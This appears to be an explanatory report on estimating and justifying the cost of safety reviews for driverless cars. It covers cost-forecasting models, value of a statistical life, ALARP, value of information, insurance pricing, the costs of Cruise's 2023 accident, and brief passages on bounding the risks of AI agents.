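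| Basis for the number of applicants | Applicants | Cost if each applied once |
|---|---|---|
| UK makers of vehicles and their electrical equipment | 1,180 | £177 million |
| Makes of vehicle registered in four years | 241 | £36 million |
| Car industry's own count of manufacturers | just over 30 | about £4.5 million |

The department said the first two were probably too high. It thought reporting data to the government would cost at least as much as existing checks on cars in service, or about £65,000 to £75,000 a year per manufacturer.

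Later work has filled only some of the gaps. The Department for Transport assessed a permit scheme for driverless passenger services in 2025, but the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* (2026) records that the assessment gave no headline net value because the department had put a price on too few of the effects. The committee notes that the government published a further impact assessment for the permits in April 2026. The government has also decided not to charge permit fees for now, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. Outsiders will therefore have no fee from which to infer what a review costs. For the main authorisation scheme, the department was still asking for help with costs and benefits in *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, a call for evidence that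 closed in March 2026.

### Forecasting methods and where they fail

Multiplying hours by wages works when somebody can list the tasks. An estimate of 145 hours for a location form might be wrong by half, but it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten. The time needed to search for hazards that nobody has listed depends on what turns up, so precise wage data help little. NHTSA's highest hourly rate is about three and a half times its lowest, while the hours of the two reviewers in the earlier example differed sixfold because they stopped at different points.

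Estimating by analogy avoids listing tasks, but the result depends on the comparison chosen. One government arrived at $800,000 based partly on the Irish petroleum fees, while another used type approval and arrived at no more than about a quarter of that. Neither figure is obviously wrong, and they cover slightly different work. An analogy also assumes that the new review will run into about as much trouble as the old ones did. An estimator can add an allowance for novelty, but has to judge how large it should be.

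Parametric models estimate such adjustments from past projects. COCOMO, a well-known model for software development, raises a measure of the program's size to a power, then multiplies the result by factors for things like the team's skill. In its second version, the factor for required reliability runs from 0.82, for software whose failure would be a slight inconvenience, to 1.26, for software whose failure could kill people. Moving from the lowest value to the highest adds 54% to the estimated effort.

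The scale has no higher rating, so a system that may fail fatally once in 10,000 uses gets the same factor as one that may do so once in a billion, although demonstrating the second rate takes 100,000 times as many failure-free trials. The reliability factor therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of assuring a system against rare, severe failures. This is hardly a fault in COCOMO, which was built to estimate the work of developing software.

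COSYSMO, a related model, estimates the effort of engineering a whole system. It counts requirements, interfaces, algorithms and operational scenarios, and gives more weight to difficult ones. This comes closer to what a reviewer does, since a safety case also contains requirements and scenarios to count. But a hazard the developer has overlooked adds nothing to the count. If two companies build equally complex cars and one overlooks half of the dangerous scenarios, the model will predict that that company's car is cheaper to review.

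Planners can also ignore the details and adjust the estimate by how far similar projects overran. If past reviews typically cost 40% more than their estimates, an $800,000 estimate becomes $1.12 million. This method accounts for problems that planners fail to imagine, because such problems also raised the cost of past projects. It is less reliable for extreme overruns. With nine completed reviews and no reason to think the tenth is different, there is a one-in-ten chance that the tenth will overrun by more than any of the others, and the record gives no limit on how much more. The record may also leave out reviews that companies abandoned, which could include those with the largest overruns.

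For driverless cars, the larger problem is finding nine reviews with published forecasts and outcomes. From 2016 through 2025, NHTSA issued research and demonstration exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles in over 360 projects. If the agency published the expected and actual length of each review, forecasters would have a useful basis for comparison, though an imperfect one, because commercial services would probably need more scrutiny than research projects.

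### A worked example with a second round

An estimator who can't defend a single figure can give a range instead. Estimators usually assign probabilities to the possible values of each uncertain cost, then have a computer draw thousands of combinations and count how often each total occurs. If only a few combinations are possible, the estimator can list them all in a table and calculate the probabilities exactly.

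Take a company that has to buy a full assessment and spends $107,000 on its own staff's work, as in NHTSA's estimate. Assume the first review costs $600,000, $800,000 or $1.2 million, depending on how unfamiliar the system is. There is a 60% chance that it ends there. There is a 25% chance of a minor problem, which takes a second round at one-eighth of the original price, and a 15% chance of a serious one, which means repeating the whole review. (The probabilities and the range of first-round prices are invented.)

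| Price of first review | No second round (60%) | Partial second round (25%) | Full second round (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 (30%) | $707,000 | $782,000 | $1,307,000 |
| $800,000 (50%) | $907,000 | $1,007,000 | $1,707,000 |
| $1,200,000 (20%) | $1,307,000 | $1,457,000 | $2,507,000 |

The most likely total is $907,000, and a company that budgets that amount has a better than even chance of covering the cost. The average is higher, at about $1.08 million, and roughly one company in ten would pay $1.7 million or more, nearly twice the most likely total. These totals exclude the cost of fixing the car and of keeping it off the road in the meantime.

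An unfamiliar system is probably both slower to review and more likely to contain a serious flaw, but the table treats the price of the first review and the chance of a serious problem as unrelated. Suppose the chance of a full second round is 5% for the cheapest review, 13% for the middle one and 35% for the most expensive. The overall chance of a second round is still 15%, but the chance of the $2.5 million outcome rises from 3% to 7%. Simulations that draw each cost separately can leave out this link, and so tend to understate the worst totals.

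The example also stops after two rounds, but real reviews can continue for longer. If every full review had an even chance of leading to another, companies would need two reviews on average, but one company in 16 would need at least five. Both figures depend on that probability, which nobody has measured for driverless cars. Simulations can estimate the consequences of a guessed probability, but running more of them doesn't make the guess more accurate.

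A cheap preliminary check might narrow the range. If it identified the companies with a serious flaw, the expected cost would be about $1.75 million for them and $960,000 for the rest, excluding the cost of the check. Assessors could then quote for the next stage instead of the whole job. But a quick check will mostly catch obvious flaws, and a subtle one would still come as a surprise late in the review, when it is most expensive.

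### Will automation make reviews cheaper?

Automation could take over some of the work. NHTSA suggested that companies might automatically collect and organise the data for their quarterly reports, which could reduce an estimated cost of $57,492 a year. The Regulatory Policy Committee thought the UK department could say more in its analysis about whether technology might replace some regulatory monitoring and assurance. Software can already search long documents, check calculations and replay recorded drives, and language models can suggest weaknesses in a safety argument.

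The saving depends on which work becomes cheaper. If software completed all the forms, protocols and plans in an AV STEP application for free, a company that had to buy an assessment would save about $81,000, or 9% of its total cost. Reducing the assessor's fee could save more. Suppose 60% of an assessor's work is searching and recalculating, and 40% is deciding whether the argument is sound. If tools cut the cost of the first part by 90%, the fee would fall by 54%. Eliminating that cost entirely would cut the fee by 60% at most.

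The economic argument against this is that checking will become scarcer as automation improves. The same tools that help reviewers also help developers write software, run simulations and draft safety cases, so there will be more to check. If each review costs 54% less but companies release five times as many versions that need one, total spending on reviews more than doubles. Automated drafting does not increase the number of people who can judge whether a safety argument is sound, and their pay is likely to rise. Their number might eventually fall if software takes over the routine work through which junior engineers now learn to recognise a bad argument.

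The argument is weaker where a computer can check a claim conclusively. It can confirm, for example, that a proof is valid or that an AI agent has no permission to delete a backup, and it can repeat the check after every update at almost no cost. Developers who base more of their safety case on such claims should see review costs fall. Much of the risk on the road is harder to reduce to such claims, because reviewers often have to judge whether the developer has thought of everything that could happen there.

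To answer that question, testers would have to test the checking tool itself. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one serious flaw in 100, they would need about 300 known flaws, and the tool would have to find every one. Because people had already discovered those flaws, this result would be weaker evidence that the tool can find flaws that people overlook. If every assessor used the same tool, they might all miss the same hazard, so a second opinion would be worth much less than it is now.

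Legal responsibility will probably keep people involved as well. Under the British plans that the Department for Transport assessed, the manager who signs off a safety case could go to prison for withholding or misrepresenting safety information if someone died as a result. The manager can defend the decision by showing due diligence, so will probably want experienced people to check whatever the software approves.

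Automation will therefore probably make routine reviews cheaper, and their cost easier to predict, before it lowers the cost of assurance against rare, high-impact failures. Estimators could already forecast routine hours fairly well. If those hours shrink, a larger share of the remaining cost will depend on how long experts spend looking for rare hazards and what they find.

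## How much spending on a rare event can be justified

How long experts should keep looking for rare hazards depends on how much finding one is worth. Economists, regulators, engineers and insurers each have a way of estimating this, and their figures for the same hazard can differ greatly.

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars drives 200 million miles a year, and about once in a billion miles a fault causes a crash that kills five people. The fleet would have such a crash every five years on average, so the expected number of deaths is one a year.

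In practice, nobody would know the rate this precisely. If the cars had driven a billion miles and had one such crash, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from one in 40 billion miles to one in 180 million. A reasonable range to consider is therefore one in 10 billion miles to one in 100 million, or 0.1 to 10 expected deaths a year.

### The price of a prevented death

Economists compare safety with money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount an authority assigns to a reduction in risk that prevents one expected death. It is not the price of any particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

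That is the current official US figure, according to the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes.

In cost-benefit analysis, a safety measure is worth buying if it costs less than the harm it prevents. The most it can be worth in a year is

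*M* × *λ* × *d* × *V* × *f*

where *M* is the number of miles, *λ* is the failure rate per mile, *d* is the number of deaths per failure, *V* is the value of a statistical life and *f* is the share of the risk that the measure removes. Removing the whole risk in the example is worth $14.2 million a year, or about 7 cents a mile. If the rate is one in 10 billion miles, the sum falls to $1.42 million. If it is one in 100 million, the sum rises to $142 million.

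The main argument for using one value everywhere is consistency. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* argues that wider use of such values would increase safety spending in some areas and reduce it where the benefits do not justify the cost. If one agency pays $20 million for each death it prevents and another pays $5 million, moving $20 million from the first to the second would prevent three more deaths.

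### ALARP and gross disproportion

British law usually requires companies to spend more than cost-benefit analysis would justify. They must reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The principle comes from a 1949 case, Edwards v National Coal Board. According to the judgment, as quoted in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should receive.

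Under the *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, a company can reject a safety measure if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor". The courts have never said how large the factor should be, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE's rules of thumb are a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

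The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Using 2003 values, including £1,336,800 per death, HSE puts the benefit of eliminating the risk at £9,283. With a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to 10 times that benefit, which is about £93,000, or less than £4,000 a year.

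The table applies the British factors to the fleet, using the US value of a statistical life.

| Crash happens once in | Expected deaths a year | Cost-benefit limit | ALARP, factor of 2 | ALARP, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion miles | 0.1 | $1.42 million | $2.84 million | $14.2 million |
| 1 billion miles | 1 | $14.2 million | $28.4 million | $142 million |
| 100 million miles | 10 | $142 million | $284 million | $1.42 billion |

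ALARP can widen the range of justified spending because higher risks call for higher factors. An assessor who used a factor of 2 for the lowest rate and 10 for the highest would get spending limits 500 times apart, instead of 100.

HSE requires a company that wants to reject a measure to account for this uncertainty. Suppose the fleet's operator uses the middle rate and a factor of 10 to reject a measure that costs $500 million a year, about 35 times its benefit and 3.5 times the permitted ratio. The true rate could be ten times higher, so HSE would not find the calculation compelling. HSE also lets companies discount future costs more steeply than future safety benefits. At its rates of 3.5% and 1.5%, a cost 20 years away counts for about half its value and a safety benefit for about three-quarters.

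Supporters of a high factor can argue that companies tend to underestimate their own risks, and that the people in danger do not share the profits. The objection is that a factor of 10 allows spending $142 million to prevent one death, when the same money might prevent ten elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed UK nuclear regulation for the government, reported that many stakeholders wanted a re-evaluation of how ALARP is applied, partly because people interpret it differently.

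### Deciding without a probability

Break-even analysis starts with the cost *C* of a measure and finds the failure rate at which it would just pay for itself:

*λ** = *C* / (*M* × *d* × *V* × *f*)

Suppose a second type of sensor costs $5 million a year and would halve the risk of the five-death crash. The sensor breaks even if the crash rate without it is one in 1.42 billion miles. The operator only has to judge whether the actual rate is above or below that, not estimate it exactly. US officials have used this method for security rules, where nobody could say how likely an attack was.

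The method is most useful when the break-even crash rate is far outside the plausible range. If the sensor cost $100,000 a year, it would break even at one crash in 71 billion miles, and few engineers would claim that their cars were safer than that. At $5 million a year, the break-even rate is within the plausible range, so reasonable people could still disagree. The fleet would have to drive 4.3 billion miles without such a crash, which would take 21 years, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below break-even.

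Solving the same equation for *f* gives the share of one year's risk that an assessment must remove to pay for itself. NHTSA estimated that an independent assessment would cost $800,000. At that price, the assessment must remove about 6% of the risk at the middle rate, 56% at the lowest rate and 0.6% at the highest.

### What more evidence is worth

An operator who is unsure whether to buy a safety measure can pay for more evidence first. The value of information is how much better the decision is expected to turn out as a result:

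value of information = (expected cost of the best choice now) − (average expected cost of the best choice after seeing the evidence)

Suppose the fault in the example causes crashes only on freeways, so the operator could eliminate the risk by keeping its cars off them. Suppose also that the operator gives the lowest of the three crash rates a 40% chance of being the true one, the middle rate 50% and the highest 10% (these probabilities are invented). The expected harm from staying on freeways is then $21.9 million a year. The next table shows how much it would be worth to learn the true rate, depending on how much profit the operator would lose by leaving freeways.

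| Yearly cost of leaving freeways | Best choice now | When perfect information would change it | Value of perfect information, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Leave | Never | Nothing |
| $10 million | Leave | If the rate is the lowest | $3.4 million |
| $30 million | Stay | If the rate is the highest | $11.2 million |
| $150 million | Stay | Never | Nothing |

In the last row, the cars may be killing ten people a year, but evidence about the rate has no value for this decision because even at the highest rate, the harm comes to $142 million, which is less than the cost of leaving freeways. Many people would object to an operator that stayed on freeways for that reason, but more testing would not resolve their objection, which is to how the operator weighs lives against profit.

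Real evidence is imperfect, so it is worth less than perfect evidence. If a simulation gave the operator as much information as 200 million miles of real driving, it would have an 82% chance of showing no fatal crash, which would lower the expected harm to $10.2 million a year. Otherwise the expected harm would rise to $73.4 million. The average, weighted by probability, is $21.9 million, the same as before the simulation.

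The simulation is therefore worth nothing to an operator that will stay on freeways whatever the result. But if leaving costs $30 million, the operator would leave after a bad result and save $43.4 million. A bad result has an 18.5% chance, so the simulation is worth about $8 million for each year the decision applies.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that act on stored information. Suppose an agent has a customer's address from sixty days ago. It may not be worth checking the address before sending routine papers, but the agent should check before sending something valuable. If the stakes are high enough and the check is unreliable, the agent should skip the check and decline to send the item, because even a confirmation would leave too much doubt.

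Suppose an agent must decide whether to send a parcel to an address that has a 10% chance of being wrong. Declining to send it costs $20, and a free check of the address is right 95% of the time. The chance that the address is wrong rises to 68% if the check contradicts it and falls to 0.6% if the check confirms it. The agent should send a parcel worth less than about $29 even if the check contradicts the address, and should decline to send one worth more than about $3,440 even if the check confirms it. The check can therefore change the agent's decision only for parcels worth between those two amounts.

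Wang and colleagues built this rule into a program that decides when an agent should check its memory. In a simulated set of office-style tasks, the program spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither policy let through a harmful action that it should have stopped.

### Testing a weld inspector under ALARP

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, use the value of information to decide how much testing a machine-learning model needs. They recommend that safety auditors work through five steps:

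1. Identify the decisions that depend on the model's output, and what happens if the output is wrong.
2. Check that the company has looked for sources of error and measured the model's reliability as a range of probabilities, not a single score.
3. Match the amount of testing to the consequences, using the value of information.
4. Check who is responsible for developing, testing and monitoring the model.
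5. Record why the remaining risk is tolerable and why reducing it further would be disproportionate.

Their example is a neural network that detects weld defects in X-ray images. It classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. The researchers compared three ways of inspecting the welds: using only a human inspector, who charges £350 an image and is assumed to be perfect; using only the network; or calling the inspector only when the network classifies an image as showing one of the two more serious defects. The table shows the expected cost per image, including repairs and later failures.

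| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Network, then inspector for serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas pockets) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration (weld too shallow) | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The last row shows that a rare failure can dominate the cost even when nobody has observed it. The network recognised all 60 welds that lacked penetration. But 60 successes cannot rule out an occasional miss, so the researchers' method still gives a one-in-64 chance that the network will call such a weld sound. A failed weld costs £97,500 on average under their assumptions, so this chance adds about £1,500 to the expected cost per image.

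To find out what more testing is worth, the researchers generate many values for the network's true reliability that are consistent with the test results. For each value, they find the cost of the cheapest of the three methods, then average these costs. The value of perfect information is the cost of the single method that looks cheapest now minus this average.

For welds that lack penetration, using an inspector is the cheapest option on current evidence. Perfect testing might show that the network hardly ever misses this defect, in which case the project could save the inspector's fee. This testing is therefore worth about £51 an image, or £5,107 for a project with 100 such images. Real tests are imperfect, so that project should reject any quote for further testing above £5,107. For sound welds, even perfect testing is worth nothing, because the researchers do not expect better knowledge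 of the network's errors to change the choice of method.

The method directs testing to where it can change a decision, which may not be where the model is least certain. The £5,107 applies to welds that all have the same defect. A real project has to choose a method before it knows which welds are defective, so its spending ceiling would depend on the mix of sound and defective welds. Di Francesco and colleagues also treat risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth. HSE's standard is stricter, since the cost has to be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

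### What an insurer would charge

An insurer has to put a price on rare events and loses money if the price is too low. Its premium covers the average claim plus a return on the capital it holds for bad years:

premium = expected claims + (required return × capital)

Suppose each crash leads to claims of $71 million, which is five times the value of a statistical life. The insurer holds enough capital to pay every claim in at least 99.5% of years and needs an 8% return on it. (Actual claims could be much higher or lower, and this leaves out the insurer's running costs.)

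| Crash happens once in | Expected claims a year | Capital held | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion miles | $1.42 million | $71 million | $7.1 million |
| 1 billion miles | $14.2 million | $142 million | $25.6 million |
| 100 million miles | $142 million | $426 million | $176 million |

The insurer needs enough capital to pay for a crash, however rare it is, so the premium is five times the expected claims at the lowest crash rate but only 1.2 times at the highest. Between those two rates, expected claims rise by a factor of 100 and premiums by a factor of 25.

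Insurance can justify more spending on prevention than cost-benefit analysis does. Reducing the rate from one in a billion miles to one in 10 billion prevents harm worth $12.8 million a year, but it lowers the premium by $18.5 million. Supporters of this approach add that an insurer has good reason to check an operator's claims and can charge safer operators less. However, the insurer does not know which row of the table applies either, because it has plenty of data on ordinary crashes but very little on a fault that has caused one crash or none.

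### What one accident cost Cruise

Cruise, the robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, shows how much an operator can lose from a single rare event. On October 2, 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled the car over instead of keeping it still.

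The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, 2023 (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Two days later, the company stopped its driverless cars throughout the US, and in November it recalled the software on 950 driving systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company spent three weeks reviewing driving records and running simulations to assess the risk, and its estimate still spanned a factor of ten. At those rates, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year would have between 2 and 20 such collisions.

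By the time of the recall, Cruise had a software update that would have kept the car still. If Cruise had known about the fault earlier, preventing the dragging would probably have been cheap, so most of the cost would have been in finding the fault.

The pedestrian survived and received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million, according to an unnamed source cited by Mathews (2024) in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian*. Claims Journal's *GM's Cruise Pays More Than $8 Million in Robotaxi Settlement* (2024) gives the same range, also from an unnamed source.

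Cruise also paid three penalties, all for what it told or failed to tell officials:

- It paid California $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld details, according to GM Authority's *GM's Cruise to Pay $112,500 Fine in California Following October 2023 Incident* (2024).
- It paid NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports.
- It paid a criminal fine of $500,000 for a report that left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

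The business losses were much larger. General Motors' *GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025) lists restructuring charges for Cruise of $478 million in 2023 and $1.1 billion in 2024. The charges cover halting operations, indefinitely delaying a purpose-built robotaxi called the Origin, and merging Cruise's technical work into GM's. The next table compares these sums with the 2023 US value of a statistical life, $13.2 million.

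| Cost | Amount | Multiple of the value of a statistical life |
|---|---|---|
| Injury settlement | $8 million to $12 million | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Three penalties | $2.1 million | 0.2 |
| Restructuring charges, 2023 | $478 million | 36 |
| Restructuring charges, 2024 | $1,103 million | 84 |
| Total | about $1.59 billion | about 121 |

Regulators value an injury at less than a death, so by their measure the total cost is more than 121 times the pedestrian's loss. The settlement and penalties together roughly equal the official value of one death. Nearly all the rest is the cost of halting operations and then closing the business.

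The accident probably did not cause all of that. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) attributes the decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition, without mentioning the accident. Cruise had lost $3.4 billion before tax in 2023 on revenue of $102 million, so GM might have closed the business anyway. Mathews also reports that regulators found the company had not been forthcoming enough, so it is hard to separate the cost of the accident from the cost of concealing part of it. The 2023 charge is the safer figure because GM recorded it a year before deciding to close the business.

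If every crash in the fleet example cost the operator another $478 million, the operator's expected loss would rise by about $96 million a year, nearly seven times the value of the lives lost. A prudent operator could therefore justify far more safety spending than a regulator's cost-benefit analysis would. A regulator has less reason to count these losses, because some of a failed company's customers and engineers will move to its rivals. HSE doesn't require companies to consider reputation, share price or market share, though it acknowledges that these can strongly influence their decisions.

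### When unseen disasters dominate the sum

All these methods multiply a probability by a loss, which is a problem if the worst losses are too rare for anyone to have seen. Suppose the fleet can have accidents that kill 50, 500 or 5,000 people as well as those that kill 5, for example because a faulty update reaches every car at once. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident five times rarer, the four sizes of accident contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 expected deaths a year. Preventing all of them would be worth $213 million a year, and more than half of that would come from preventing an accident expected once in 625 years.

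If each step makes accidents 20 times rarer instead, the total falls to 1.9 expected deaths and $27 million a year. No operator could tell from its record which assumption is right, since even the 50-death accident would happen only once in 25 years under the first and once in 100 years under the second.

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman made a more general version of this argument about climate change. With limited data, analysts are unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the probability they calculate for extreme outcomes. If people would also give up almost anything to avoid the very worst outcomes, the expected loss has no upper limit. Analysts can set a limit, but their estimate then depends on which limit they choose.

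Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that this result holds only under special assumptions about how likely extreme losses are and how much people would sacrifice to avoid them. A fleet's losses also have a real limit, which the operator can lower. If the operator never ran the same software on more than a tenth of its cars, a faulty update might kill 500 people instead of 5,000. Under the first assumption, expected deaths would then fall from 15 a year to 7.8. This would be an improvement whatever the probability of the worst accident, although running ten versions of the software would create other costs and risks.

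Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, recommend a similar approach for AI agents. They argue that an agent's benefits build up gradually over many successful tasks, while a failure such as a deleted database is abrupt and hard to reverse, so the possible loss appears unlimited. They propose isolating agents and making their actions reversible. If a company can restore a deleted database in an hour, the most it can lose from the deletion is roughly an hour's work. Limiting losses this way is harder for cars, because a crash cannot be undone.

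### Losses larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it owns. If a failure causes a loss *L* and the company has assets *A*, its own expected loss in a year is

*M* × *λ* × (the smaller of *L* and *A*)

If the fleet's operator has assets of $20 million, it can pay only that much of the $71 million of harm each crash does, so its expected loss is $4 million a year instead of $14.2 million. A measure that prevented every crash for $10 million a year would cost less than the harm it prevented, but more than it saved the company. The gap between the harm and what the operator pays is widest for the rarest and worst failures.

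Cruise's losses seem to be evidence of the opposite, but Cruise had a rich parent company, GM. According to GM's accounts, Cruise's liabilities exceeded its assets by $896 million at the end of 2024, though it owed much of that money to GM. An independent start-up in the same position might have had nothing left to compensate victims.

Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap because the operator pays for the risk in advance. But policies usually have a limit, and the problem returns for losses above it. An operator would need a $71 billion policy to cover the 5,000-death accident at the official value of a life. Regulators can also require safety measures whether or not the company can easily afford them. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, takes the view in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* that a firm's ability to pay should not affect what is reasonably practicable.

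### Whether safety duties have a price

Some safety engineers object to weighing every risk against money. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) argues that safety means satisfying a set of constraints, not minimising a sum of risks. A car might have to avoid negligent driving and any behaviour that would justify a recall, even if its total risk were acceptable. Koopman also questions what it means to multiply a near-zero probability by a catastrophic loss.

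One constraint is who bears the risk. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them in the Tenderloin, an economically distressed district. A cost-benefit total would be the same if all 74 had happened there, but residents might reasonably object to bearing all of that risk.

Economists can reply that a constraint also has a price, even if nobody states it. If a rule costs $100 million a year and prevents 0.1 expected deaths a year, society is paying $1 billion for each death prevented, about 70 times the official value. The same money might save far more people if a city spent it on safer crossings. A rule that delays relatively safe cars may also lead to more deaths in the meantime.

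The two positions are closer than they sound, because regulators who use cost-benefit analysis also restrict it. HSE doesn't allow a company to use it to justify an intolerable risk, avoid a legal duty or excuse poor engineering. A company also can't use it to depart from established good practice, unless the company shows that its alternative is at least as effective. For driverless cars, a regulator could require every operator to keep out of active construction closures whatever the cost, and use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a second type of sensor is worth $5 million a year. It would be hard to decide which duties should apply regardless of cost, since new technology has little established good practice to draw on.
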